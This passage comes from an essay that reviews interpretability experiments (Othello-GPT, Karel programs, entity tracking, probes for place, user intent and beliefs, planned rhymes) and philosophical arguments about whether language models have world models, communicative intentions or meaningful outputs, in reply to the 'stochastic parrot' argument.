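They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes did badly when they had to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, raised their accuracy to as much as 99.6% by having them classify discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move.

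Both groups also changed the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered them until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. In half of the tests, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the averages for those boards were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have copied its answers for these boards from training games, since no game contains them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc this way, with an average of 0.02 mistakes.

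The network, called Othello-GPT, therefore carries information about the board and uses it to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and found very similar board features in all of them.

The board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, which should not happen if the network always worked out the board first. They suggest that late in the game the network may use simpler rules, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the current player's discs or lies at the edge of the board. Changing the board in the activations still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network probably uses both methods.

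### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

A chess player who knows the position can answer new questions about it, such as who has more pieces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on sequences can do something similar. They retrained each network on a few examples of a new task and examined how it generalised.

In Othello, the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and retrained the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. They scored both tendencies on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

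| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After training, the transformer predicted legal moves well but was no more likely to generalise from the board than before. Training made four other kinds of network better at predicting legal moves but less likely to generalise from the board.

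A further test by Vafa and colleagues suggests why. They retrained a network to output the whole board, and it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. They conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This is to be expected, because its training did not require it to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

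These results are compatible with those from the probes that could read nearly every square. Activations can contain the whole board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and 100 arbitrary labels may not be enough for the network to learn to rely on the board. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the board is absent, and better evidence that the network does not use the board as its default description of a game. Networks with higher scores were also better at learning real functions of the board, such as which colour had more discs.

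Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written out as a sequence of positions, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to output the force and then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. For one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure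 recovered Newton's law every time.

A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and so can't be worked out from it, but that doesn't seem to explain the network's failure. Vafa and colleagues had included two correct forces from each test system in the retraining data, which should have helped with anything that stays constant, such as the masses. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and still got a nonsensical law.

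The experiment shows that a network can predict a domain very accurately without having learned the laws behind it. The network could still have a different model of the solar system. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and we would still say that Kepler had a model of the planets. Vafa and colleagues tested specifically for Newton's model, and they acknowledge that their method can only test for a model the researcher has specified in advance.

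### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024) describes the closest real counterpart to Bender and Koller's Java example. They used Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Each of their 500,000 training texts listed five starting grids, the five grids a program had turned them into, and then the program itself. The texts never included the grids in between.

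Jin and Rinard trained a standard transformer to predict the next token of these texts. About a fifth of the way through training, it wrote the same program of nine instructions to pick up a marker for every set of grids. By the end, 92.4% of its programs turned new starting grids into the required final grids.

While the network was writing a program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations after each instruction and ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot would be at that point. They then trained probes to read from the activations which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting position, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

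A powerful probe might learn to run the program itself, even if the activations contained only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. To test for this, Jin and Rinard redefined the instructions, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new definitions, and trained new probes to read that from the same activations. If the activations contained only the grids and the list, the new probes should be about as accurate as the original ones. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over the three properties.

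| Probe | Real definitions | Left and right swapped | Definitions reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Non-linear, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Non-linear, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real definitions, which suggests that the network had tracked the robot. The reshuffled definitions produce the biggest drop, but they may make the robot harder to follow, because four of the five instructions turn it, compared with two in real Karel. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and there the drop is only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points. But we would expect a fairly small drop even if the network does track the robot, because a probe can easily get the mirror image of a path from the path itself.

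This is reasonable evidence that the network represents the robot's position, but it is weaker than the evidence from Othello. Jin and Rinard changed the definitions and not the activations, so they did not directly test whether the network uses the position to choose its next instruction. The probes did become more accurate as the network's programs improved over the second half of training, as we would expect if the network uses the position.

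Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be after instructions that the network had not yet written. Two instructions ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, slightly better than the 75.6% from assuming that nothing changes. One instruction ahead, it did worse than this assumption (79.2% against 83.9%), so these results are only weak evidence that the network plans ahead.

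Jin and Rinard's network saw inputs and outputs as well as code, so its success does not show that Bender and Koller were wrong about their Java example. But it does count against their claim that a learner could get meaning from unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. As Jin and Rinard point out, their network was trained only to predict the next token. Nobody told it which tokens were inputs or outputs, or how either related to the program.

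Jin and Rinard placed five matching examples before every program, which makes their training data much tidier than the code on GitHub. A defender of Bender and Koller could object that this helped the model. It did, but tidying the data is different from building an ability into the learner. A better objection is that the grids are also strings, so the training text can contain everything that a Karel program is about, which is not true of a text about coconuts.

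### Beakers, chests and boxes

Stories are a harder test, since they describe things that are not in the text. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, presented their experiment as a response to Bender and Koller. They took BART and T5, two language models trained to restore missing text, and trained them further on simple instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on simple transcripts of text adventure games in which the player opens chests and picks up keys. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is now empty, even though this is not stated in the text.

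Li, Nye and Andreas trained linear probes to read such facts from the activations. The table shows how often the probe for T5 got every fact right about a single object and about the whole situation, alongside the results of simpler methods.

| Method | One beaker | All beakers | One game object | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
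| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The results for the games are quite strong, and the model had learned much of what it needed from ordinary text. When the model had no extra training on games, the probe still got the whole situation right 38.9% of the time, compared with at most 14.4% for a network trained only on the games. The results for the beakers are weaker, because assuming that nothing has happened to a beaker works nearly as well as the probe.

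An intervention on T5's activations supports the probe results. Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts that were identical except that one ended with someone emptying the first beaker and the other with someone emptying the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but 75.4% of T5's continuations were now consistent with this, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. They acknowledged that even at best the probe recovered the whole situation only about half the time, in tasks that most people would find very simple, and that Bender and Koller's coconut catapult involves a far richer world.

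In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that two larger models, CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, seem to go back over the earlier text when a detail becomes relevant, rather than keep a running record of the situation and update it after each sentence. The researchers gave the models descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them, then the start of a sentence about what one box contained. At the end of the text, probes for whether an object was in that box were nearly 90% accurate, but probes for where every object was stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%.

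The models also handle removals oddly. When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the activations for the word "jar" acquire what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes the model less likely to name the jar later. The activations for the box number also contain information about the removal, but erasing it there did not affect the answer. In effect, the model treats the jar as removed from every box, not just Box 2. The original test did not expose this because it never contained two objects of the same kind, so Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which this shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answer.

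| Text | CodeLlama (13 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from one box when another also holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two cases, which shows that the researchers had found a real mechanism. This mechanism can support either side of the debate. The tag is an abstract state that works for many different objects, which is more than a record of which words follow which. But it attaches to the word "pill" rather than to a particular pill in a particular box. A system that tracked the things in the story would not make this mistake, so here the model is closer to tracking words.

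### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map inside Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the $R^2$ was 0.911 on places the probe had not seen in training. It was 0.835 for the year in which historical figures died, but only 0.359 for the positions of places within New York City.

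Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the activations might record only which country a place is in, and that the probe could then learn where each country is from its training examples. In that case the probe, rather than the model, would contain the map. To check, they trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. This share was 7% when the training data included the country and 16% when it did not, with chance at 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

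Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared the result with word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. It is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. Probes trained on the averaged word vectors of the same place names achieved an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2. Most of the language model's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, none of the methods ordered places or people well. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which differ for two places with the same name, predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama 2 model did.

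*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how the map gets into the vectors. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the paper proves that word vectors trained on such text will arrange the names in a curved sheet that resembles a map. Language models' representations have similar shapes. This is a reason for caution about papers such as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which finds signs of place and date in the vectors that language models produce for text and calls them "grounded information about the real world". If simple word counts contain much the same information, finding it in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model has done anything more sophisticated.

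But a model can still have a map that it built from word statistics. A cartographer could draw a good map of France from a table of the distances between every pair of towns, without visiting any of them. Barenholtz's comparison shows that we can't infer a rich world model just because a probe can read coordinates. It does not show that the model has no map, and Barenholtz explicitly leaves aside experiments in which researchers change the activations.

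Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such an experiment. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Internal features for Texas were active along the way, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore reached "Austin" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside these two steps. Claude is a weaker test of the 2020 argument than Llama 2, because its training went beyond predicting text.

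### Is a board "the world"?

Li, Hopkins and colleagues propose treating an Othello board as a "world", and they put the word in quotation marks. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that animals carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, which lets them try out an action before taking it. In 1948, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never used. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models which generate text one token at a time lack world models of this kind in principle.

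Othello-GPT has some of what Craik described, since it can identify the legal moves on a board it has never encountered, but it was not trained to compare possible moves and choose a good one. A world model in Craik's sense should also help with unexpected questions. The planet network falls short of this, because it predicts what will happen next extremely well but could not apply what it had learned to a question about forces.

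Bender and colleagues do not say how much of the world a model has to cover, or how accurate it has to be. Excluding the Othello board just because it is abstract would be unfair, because Bender and Koller accept that people can communicate about bank accounts and invented worlds. The more serious difficulty with counting it is that the rules and the list of moves fully determine the board, so the network never has to connect the symbols to anything beyond them. A model that has read about Dallas would have to make that connection to refer to the city.

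The answer therefore depends on what Bender and colleagues meant by "any model of the world". If they meant that nothing inside a language model tracks the situation a text describes, they were wrong, even about models of the time. BART and T5 already existed when they wrote the paper, and both had partial models of the chests and keys in a story and, to some extent, of the beakers. The Othello experiments also show that training a network to predict sequences can produce a far more accurate model. If Bender and colleagues meant that nothing connects such internal states to actual chests and keys, these experiments don't contradict them, because no one tested for that connection.

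"Haphazardly stitching together" is wrong on any natural reading. Othello-GPT responds correctly to boards that no sequence of moves could produce, so it can't be assembling its answers from pieces of games it has seen. The models' failures aren't haphazard either. Tang and colleagues predicted which sentences about hats and pills would cause mistakes, because the remove tag follows a definite rule. Vafa and colleagues cite two other studies that found "bags of heuristics", one in a network trained on Othello and the other in language models doing arithmetic. One could fairly describe such a network as a patchwork of rules for calculating an answer, rather than pieces of text.

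## Can activations reveal a model of the reader or a communicative intention?

The parrot passage also denies that a language model's text is grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind or in communicative intent. These two denials need separate evidence, because representing someone's intention is different from having one. A customs officer can work out that a passenger intends to smuggle something without intending to smuggle anything. There is fairly good evidence that language models represent some of what people want and believe. The evidence that the models intend anything themselves is much weaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a model's words need an intention behind them to mean anything.

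### What does the sender want?

People who show you something they made may want criticism or may just want you to be pleased for them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a model's activations distinguish these two wishes. Since the person who shared the work will read the reply, this is also a test of whether the model represents anything about its reader.

Kwon wrote 120 messages, two about each of 60 objects. The two messages in a pair had different openings but ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender was proud of the object and asked for nothing, and in the other the sender asked to hear the flaws. Kwon recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, just before it would have begun its reply, and trained a linear probe to classify the two kinds of message from those activations.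 Each kind of opening had eight wordings, and Kwon always tested the probe on a wording left out of its training data.

The probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe also reached 99% on versions of Qwen and Llama without chat training. This matters because the 2020 argument is about models trained only to predict strings.

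The probe might have been detecting something simpler, such as whether the message contained a request. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both senders make a request, one for celebration and one for bluntness. In another version, the sender only mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going in their portfolio, and the model has to infer what they want. Kwon also tried a different pair of intents, with senders who describe a difficulty and want either sympathy or a solution. The ranges in the table cover several models.

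| What the sender wants | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism, with a request only for criticism | 48% | 100% |
| Recognition or criticism, with a request for either | 69% | 90–100% |
| Recognition or criticism, never stated | 65% | 87–95% |
| Sympathy or a solution, never stated | 57% | 71–86% |

Word counts are a weak baseline because they treat "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated, and word vectors would be a stronger one. With only eight pairs of openings, a probe could do well by detecting the general vocabulary of criticism. The unstated version is better evidence on this point, although birthdays and portfolios also have associations. Kwon checked one of these, warmth, by training a probe on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. The probe was right 83% of the time for Qwen but only 63% for Llama, so warmth may explain part of Llama's result.

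### Does the model act on it?

When senders wanted only recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave them that 65% of the time and offered unrequested feedback the rest of the time. When Kwon added a direction to the model's activations as it wrote, the figure rose to 98%. Telling the model what the sender wanted worked almost as well (93%), but telling it to consider what the person was looking for reduced the original 65% to 45%. Without any intervention, three of the six models in the study already respected the sender's wish 82% to 93% of the time.

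The direction came from a classifier trained on the two kinds of message, but Kwon had to search for a layer where adding it worked. At layer 24, where the probe was perfect, steering had almost no effect. Where steering did work, the margin over chance was narrow. Over 24 messages, steering one way along the direction rather than the other changed the number of replies with feedback by 14, and the most effective of 48 random directions changed it by 13. For sympathy and solutions, the real direction did no better than random ones.

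It is also unclear whether this direction represents what the sender wants. Adding it reduced feedback even for people who had asked for it, from 77% to 7% of replies in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. We would expect this if adding the direction made the model treat every sender as wanting recognition, but also if it simply suppressed feedback. Kwon rejects the second explanation because the direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But a network may have more than one direction that suppresses feedback. A better test would be to add the direction and ask the model what the sender was hoping for. If adding it altered the represented intent, the model's answer should change too.

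### How much of the intent is that?

Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving the intent $i$ given the expression $e$. Kwon's probe retrieves only a coarse property of $i$:

$$f(i) \in \{\text{recognise},\ \text{evaluate}\}$$

Someone might send the birdhouse message because they want a compliment on the joints, because their brother said they would never finish it, or because they are nervous about giving it to their mother soon. All three intents have the same value of $f$. Even Priya had eight possible intents, and a two-way label would only narrow them to four.

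This gap is a matter of degree. Twenty independent labels of this kind could distinguish about a million intents, and there is no reason to think a wish for recognition is the only thing models detect.

A second gap would remain no matter how many labels researchers could read. The sender's intent is about a birdhouse, but a model trained to predict text could learn to distinguish Kwon's messages only because different kinds of reply tend to follow them. The probe would be just as accurate if the activation represented only that congratulations come next. The result counts against the claim that nothing in a text-only model tracks what its reader wants, but someone who accepts the 2020 argument can still deny that the model has retrieved $i$.

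### Who is reading, and who knows what?

A model's activations also contain information about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of different ages, genders, levels of education and socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes to read these attributes from the activations of a chat version of Llama 2, after adding a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) to the end of the user's last message. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on new conversations. Probes without the added sentence did almost as well, so the activations contained this information even without it.

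To find out whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards opposite kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match the two resulting replies to the users. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the effects were unpleasant. For example, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

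The probes were less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 participants, they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Over whole conversations, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man noticed that the probe had classified him as a woman and that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The model seems to have made this mistake, not just the probe, so these activations also meet Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of error. But age and income are not states of mind, so the model's representation of its reader was roughly like a first impression.

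Beliefs are closer to what Bender and colleagues had in mind. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama 3 short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup. They also ran it on a second story, in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the second run into the first.

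Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as we would expect if the model had already found its answer by then. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These earlier activations seem to contain something like "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. The model then looks up that drink in the text.

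That mechanism could be just a record of who did what. The more interesting tests also specified whether one character could see the other. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer to what he believes is in her cup is "unknown". Copying in the activations from a matching sentence in which he can see her made the model name the drink instead. So the belief the model attributes to Bob depends on what he could see, not only on what is in the cup.

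Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results describe how it succeeds, not how often. They also warn against treating the mechanism as a sign of human-like intentionality. Bob is a character in a story, not the model's reader. A model might use the same mechanism to keep track of what its reader knows, but the experiment did not test this.

Models do not always use what they have inferred about beliefs. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested a situation much like Priya's. One character asks another "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, he should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If both know it, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can be opened. GPT-4o-mini often chose an action that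 did not fit the characters' beliefs. The test was run in November 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini failed to represent the beliefs, because Qwen often failed to act on a wish that a probe could read perfectly.

### Planned rhymes

An intention has to guide what someone does. The best-known candidate for an intention inside a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

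*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of activations that might be called a plan: those a probe can use to predict the coming rhyme, and those that change the rhyme when researchers replace them. Only the second kind is plausibly an intention, and the Claude result is of that kind.

It is not clear how common such planning is. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the original study found features for the planned word in only about half of its poems. The paper also reports tests for the same effect in open models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Changing the activations at the line break never redirected the rhyme, but making the same changes just before the rhyming word did. These smaller models seem to choose a rhyme only when they get to it.

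*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen-3 family do better. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second, at least in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. But the words in between did little to prepare for the new rhyme, whereas a poet who has decided to end on "rabbit" will usually write a line that leads up to a rabbit. When the researchers gave a model the words it had written before the new rhyme, without changing its activations, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

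Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for planning in code and cooking that failed because the small models had no suitable features to look for, though they may still plan in those domains. Since rhyme belongs to form, a system with no access to meaning could plan a rhyme.

### Grice's conditions

Planning a rhyme is very different from having a communicative intention, because meaning something by an utterance, in Grice's sense, requires an intention about a hearer. The table compares the planned "rabbit" with Grice's conditions and suggests what researchers would have to find instead.

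| The speaker intends ... | Does the planned "rabbit" qualify? | What would count in favour |
|---|---|---|
| to produce an effect in a hearer | No, the plan is for a word | A state for what the reader will come to believe or do, which guides the wording |
| the hearer to recognise that intention | No | A state for what the reader thinks the model is trying to do |
| that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason | No | Different behaviour when the reader has independent proof |

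Suppose a model is helping to run Priya's house, and researchers find a state in it for "Tom will believe that the kitchen is smoky" and change it to "Tom will believe that the kitchen is on fire". If the state is an intention, the model should now write something else, and choose its words according to what Tom already knows. If he misunderstands, it should try other words. To test the last condition, the researchers could let the model attach a photograph. Tom would believe a photograph of the fire whatever he thought the model intended, as in Grice's example of the compromising photograph. If the model can only tell him, he has to see that it is serious before he will believe it. A model with Gricean intentions should treat the two cases differently.

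Grice did not require speakers to plan consciously, so states like these would be serious candidates. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that communicative intentions are relatively determinate, relatively stable over time, and rationally consistent with a person's other intentions and beliefs. The planned "rabbit" is determinate enough, but it lasts for one line and has no known connection to anything else the model is doing.

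Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots could meet Grice's conditions, because their training rewards text that human raters like, whether or not it conveys any particular proposition. An intention also normally commits a person to a course of action, and it is unclear why a system that just picks the highest-scoring option would have commitments. But developers apply these rewards during training, and what the trained model computes while it writes is a separate question. The planned rhyme already looks like a small commitment, since choosing the word early affects how the line ends.

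Even an internal state that met all of Grice's conditions might represent a character's intention and not the model's own. A letter of complaint is easier to predict if you can work out what its writer wants, and Jacob Andreas conjectured in 2022 that language models learn to represent the person behind a text. A model could use the same kind of representation when it writes such a letter itself. An actor playing Iago keeps in mind Iago's plan to deceive Othello, but he doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The helpful assistant in a chatbot could also be a character. We would have more reason to attribute an intention to the model if it persisted when the model switched characters.

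### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions and beliefs. They argue that language models can't have these, so what the models write means nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention helped to determine what she literally said. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker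 to the conventions of one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" could be about a car in Britain, but not in Canada.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit, so people can meet this requirement without ever thinking about linguistic conventions, as most never do. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. She intends to talk about the animal in the sense that a thought containing the animal concept explains why she said what she said. On this definition, an implicit intention is a link between an internal representation and behaviour, and researchers can look for such links in a network.

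Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think a model has no such link. One is that it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside it could determine which one it means. This is true only of the list that enters the first layer, because the lists in later layers depend on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite papers from 2019 and 2021 that found separate word senses in BERT's activations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same mistake about names when they suggest that a model has only one encoding for "Muhammad" and might therefore refer to the boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

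They also compare how Sita and a model would answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, which is near the university. In their account, a model remembers only which tokens tend to occur together. But when Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it internally represented Texas before answering Austin, which looks a good deal like Sita's reasoning. Changing the Texas representation changed the answer, so an internal state helped to explain the output, as their definition requires.

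Another argument is that Sita chooses between different ways of saying the same thing, whereas a program may pick the model's tokens partly at random, from options that may differ in meaning. But developers can turn the randomness off, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably don't think this would make the output meaningful.

These arguments depend on what is inside a model, so findings about activations can count against them. One clear test would use a model that is about to write "bat" in a story. Researchers would look for an internal state for the animal and replace it with one for a cricket bat. If the model then described a bat made of willow instead of one hanging upside down, something inside the model would have determined which bat it was writing about.

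Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an argument that no such finding could refute. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, a model trained on English\* would end up with the same weights and activations as one trained on English, so no probe or intervention could show which language it was using.

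It is hard to stop the argument from applying to Sita too, since a pattern of firing in her brain could also have many interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that her concepts got their content from how she acquired them. They accept that someone can acquire a concept of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano just by reading a web page about him. Yet they deny that a model acquires any concepts from the web pages it processes, and they base this denial on the doubtful claims about "bat" and Jackson Heights.

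They say chatbots are useful because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, we take the word to mean the animal, because we pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the answer. This is close to the parrot passage's claim about readers.

### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, but deny that their words need such intentions to have meaning. They point out that people often say things they did not intend to say. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and loses the point. She did not intend to use the word "rats", but it still meant rats. Similarly, if a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a reminder about "the test at 4pm" that was meant for the doctor's child, and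 the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

Stone and Stojnić think that which word a speaker used depends on which entry in her mental dictionary became active and produced the sound, not on her intention. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the one for a loud noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. Which one a speaker has used depends on which entry her brain selected and on the history that connects that entry to earlier speakers.

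They argue that something similar happens in a language model. During training, passages that contain "tennis" and "serve" push the activations for "racket" one way, and passages that contain "din" and "banging" push them another. When the trained model writes "racket", it has selected one of the two words with that spelling, and the training text connects that word to its history.

This view therefore also depends on what happens inside the model. If researchers found that a model did not separate the senses of "racket", Stone and Stojnić would have trouble saying which word it had used. But little else would change their verdict, because they require very little for output to be meaningful. They say that even an imaginary program with no goals, which finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and stitches them together, would produce meaningful output. On this view, even the crudest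 stochastic parrot would produce meaningful English. The sound "Spain" would mean nothing if a gust of wind happened to make it, because it would have no connection to anyone's use of the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant did intend to speak English and to answer the question. Her slip shows that a word can have its usual meaning without a specific intention behind it, but not without any intention at all. Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though the program isn't deliberately following the rules. The comparison supports their argument only if the outputs would still be moves without the intentions of the people who built the program and play against it.

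The two sides also disagree about pronouns. One example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could determine who was wearing whose glasses. Stone and Stojnić think the rules of the language determine this, and they offer a sentence in which the rules seem to override an obvious intention: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd even though Thatcher is the only woman in it, because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan.

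This is good evidence that an intention is not always enough, but many sentences have two acceptable readings. Stone and Stojnić treat these readings as two different underlying structures. The meaning of a chatbot's ambiguous sentence would then presumably depend on which structure the model had used, and researchers could look for that structure in the activations.

### Lightweight intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider how little intention reference might require. They think a speaker can take over a word's reference from other people who use it. Someone whose only substantial belief about Peano is false (that he proved arithmetic incomplete) can still talk about Peano, so reference can't require a speaker to intend to talk about whatever fits her own beliefs. It is more plausible that she must intend to use the word for whatever it stands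 for in her community. Even this intention would have to be implicit, since small children can refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have such lightweight intentions. They note that someone might think intending requires consciousness, a theory of mind, self-representation or goals of one's own, and they warn against requiring more of models than of children. Which findings are relevant depends on which of these intending requires. The experiments on Bob and Carla are evidence about theory of mind, and the planned rhymes are weak evidence about goals, but none of these findings shows whether a model is conscious.

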